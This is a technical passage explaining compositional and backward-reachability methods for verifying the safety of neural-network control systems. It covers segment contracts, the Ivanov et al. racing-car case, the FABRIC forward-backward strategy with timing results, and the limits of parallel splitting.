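The verifier splits the trajectory in time into n segments and gives each segment i an entry set Eᵢ. The last segment's exit set is Eₙ₊₁. Under the contract for segment i, every trajectory that enters the segment in Eᵢ must stay safe and leave it in Eᵢ₊₁.

If the initial set lies inside E₁ and the contracts for all n segments hold, the whole trajectory is safe. The proof is by induction. The trajectory starts segment 1 in E₁. If it starts segment i in Eᵢ, the contract for that segment guarantees that it stays safe and ends in Eᵢ₊₁, where segment i + 1 begins.

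This takes n proofs, or fewer if segments repeat. If all segments are alike and one entry set works for each, a single proof covers any number of segments. The entry set then works like an invariant, except that trajectories may leave it during a segment as long as they return by the end of the segment.

Choosing the entry set is the difficult part. Suppose the halving system has a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and a state is bad if it is at least 1 away from zero. With one-step segments, the entry set [−0.2, 0.2] works, because halving it and adding the disturbance gives [−0.2, 0.2] again. The set [−0.1, 0.1] is too small, since a state can leave it and reach 0.15. The set [−1.5, 1.5] is too large, because it contains bad states. Trajectories that start in [−0.1, 0.1] are still safe, because they stay within [−0.2, 0.2], so a failed contract does not show that a controller is unsafe.

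When neighbouring segments differ, enlarging Eᵢ makes segment i − 1 easier to prove, because its trajectories have a larger target, but makes segment i harder to prove, because that proof must cover more starting states.

An engineer can write the entry sets by hand, or the verifier can compute them. In the joint blocks described earlier, each entry set is the box around the states at the end of the previous block. CLIPPER divides such a set further by splitting at intermediate states. A tool can also estimate entry sets from simulations or work backward from the goal.

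The same idea also applies within a single step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the one-step check of an invariant into smaller queries. These took a couple of seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. The undivided check took about a minute for the smallest networks and ran for more than an hour on the larger ones. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* divides one large network into parts and refines the assumptions that connect them, mainly to save memory. An unrolled trajectory is also one large network, so the method might work on it too.

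### A race track made of five kinds of segment

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applied contracts to a simulated model of a small autonomous racing car. Its tracks consist of straight sections and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car must never hit a wall, whatever the order of the segments.

Each of the five kinds of segment has a pre-region, where the car may enter, and a post-region, where it must leave. For each kind, a verifier must prove that the car gets from the pre-region to the post-region without a crash. The car must also pass from every post-region into the pre-region of whichever segment comes next. Any kind of segment can follow any kind, including its own, so there are 25 such transitions. A track with ten segments has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible layouts, but the five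 segment proofs and 25 transitions cover all of them and every longer track.

The car's state has four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The car steers ten times per second and travels at up to 2.4 metres per second, so it needs at least four time steps to cover a metre. Each segment proof therefore still has to cover many steps. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a closed-loop verification tool, for these proofs.

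In one version of the task, the controller receives the car's exact state. In the other, it receives only readings from a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls in several directions. A separate network uses these readings to identify the type of segment, and the main controller selects one of five steering networks based on the result. The recognition network can misidentify a segment, for instance because a sharp turn looks like a straight section until the corner comes within range. The segment proofs therefore cover the whole controller, including any steering with the wrong network.

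An algorithm proposes boxes as the pre- and post-regions. It simulates the car from random states in the current boxes. If a run ends outside the required box, the algorithm enlarges that box to include the end state. If a run crashes, its starting state must stay outside the pre-region. The algorithm looks for the smallest boxes that satisfy all these examples, and reports failure if a box would have to include a state that leads to a crash. Because the simulations only suggest the boxes, the guarantee comes from the proofs that follow.

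With this method, Ivanov and colleagues trained and verified a controller that safely completes any track built from the five kinds of segment. The guarantee is unbounded because it holds for any number of segments, and therefore any number of time steps.

The proof also depends on several simplifications, including a constant throttle and a scanner with 21 laser rays instead of 1,081, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues also trained the controllers to make the proof easier, rewarding them for staying near the middle of the track after most turns so that one segment's exit would fit the next segment's entrance. They repeated the procedure three or four times with different rewards before verification succeeded. An existing controller might have no suitable entry sets, even if it is safe.

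### Working backward from the end

Backward reachability finds the earlier states that lead to a given target. With disturbances, this can mean either the states that may reach the target or the states that must. In the disturbed halving system, let the target be the interval from 0 to 0.4. States between −0.2 and 1 reach it in one step under at least one disturbance, but only those between 0.2 and 0.6 reach it under every disturbance.

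A safety proof has to exclude every state that may reach a bad one, so the set it excludes can be too large but not too small. The reverse holds for a proof that the system reaches its goal, which can only use states that must get there.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. FABRIC splits a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the goal or the bad states. For a goal property, the forward set at step F has to lie inside the set of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal. For safety, the forward sets up to step F must contain no bad states, and the last one must contain no state that may reach a bad state within B more steps.

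The set at step F therefore serves as an entry set, which the verifier computes backward from the end of the trajectory. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) had outlined the approach two months earlier, but its definition covered only states that must reach the target.

Backward steps are usually harder than forward ones. A forward step starts from a known set, but a backward step has to search for earlier states across the whole region where the system might operate, so its bounds start out very loose. FABRIC uses a MILP to find a box around the states that may reach the target, then repeats the search inside that box to tighten it. To find states that must reach the target, it picks a smaller box and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it does.

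Akinwande and colleagues tested the backward analysis alone over five steps. For the car-like vehicle, the refined boxes had about 1/40 the volume of those from HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool. For attitude control, they had less than 1/2,900 the volume, but because the system has six variables, the boxes were only about 3.8 times narrower in each. All three new search methods found usable sets for both systems, while BURNS, an earlier tool for states that must reach the target, found none for either.

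Each system has three controllers, and the combined results below are for the medium-sized one. Used alone, forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only (s) | FABRIC, goal (s) | FABRIC, safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Car-like vehicle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
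| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

FABRIC checked both properties for the vehicle in less than half the time of forward analysis, with a 3.7-fold speedup for the largest controller. Checking both took nearly twice as long as forward analysis for attitude control and almost eight times as long for the cart.

The last forward block was probably by far the slowest, which would explain why replacing only three of the vehicle's 50 steps saved so much time. FABRIC ran four blocks of ten steps and one of seven, plus the backward steps, in about 260 seconds. If forward analysis used the same first four blocks, its last block must have taken at least three-quarters of its 1,158 seconds.

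Forward analysis also completed all of these tests at full length, so none of them extended a horizon. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and left automating that choice to future work.

### Parallel work against the growth in parts

Separate proofs can run at the same time, but this extends the horizon only a little when the number of parts grows exponentially. If each step triples the number of parts, a thousand processors add only about six steps, because they give at most a thousandfold speedup.

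Real speedups can be much smaller. On the ten-step aircraft queries that needed the MILP solver most, running VENMAS with eight parallel processes instead of one made it about 1.5 to 1.75 times faster, enough to extend the provable horizon by at most half a step. One process still had to generate all the paths. On the frozen lake, parallel processes did not speed up the safety proofs because the bounds had already ruled out every path.

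Splitting is more useful for finding violations, because the search can stop at the first part that contains one. VENMAS also checked whether the robot on the frozen lake always reaches its goal in exactly ten steps. It found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds with splitting and in 31 seconds with the single MILP.

Contracts with fixed entry sets avoid the exponential growth if suitable sets exist. The racing car's five segment proofs can run in parallel, and a longer track requires no new proofs. Blocks with computed entry sets have to run in order because each starts from the previous block's result.
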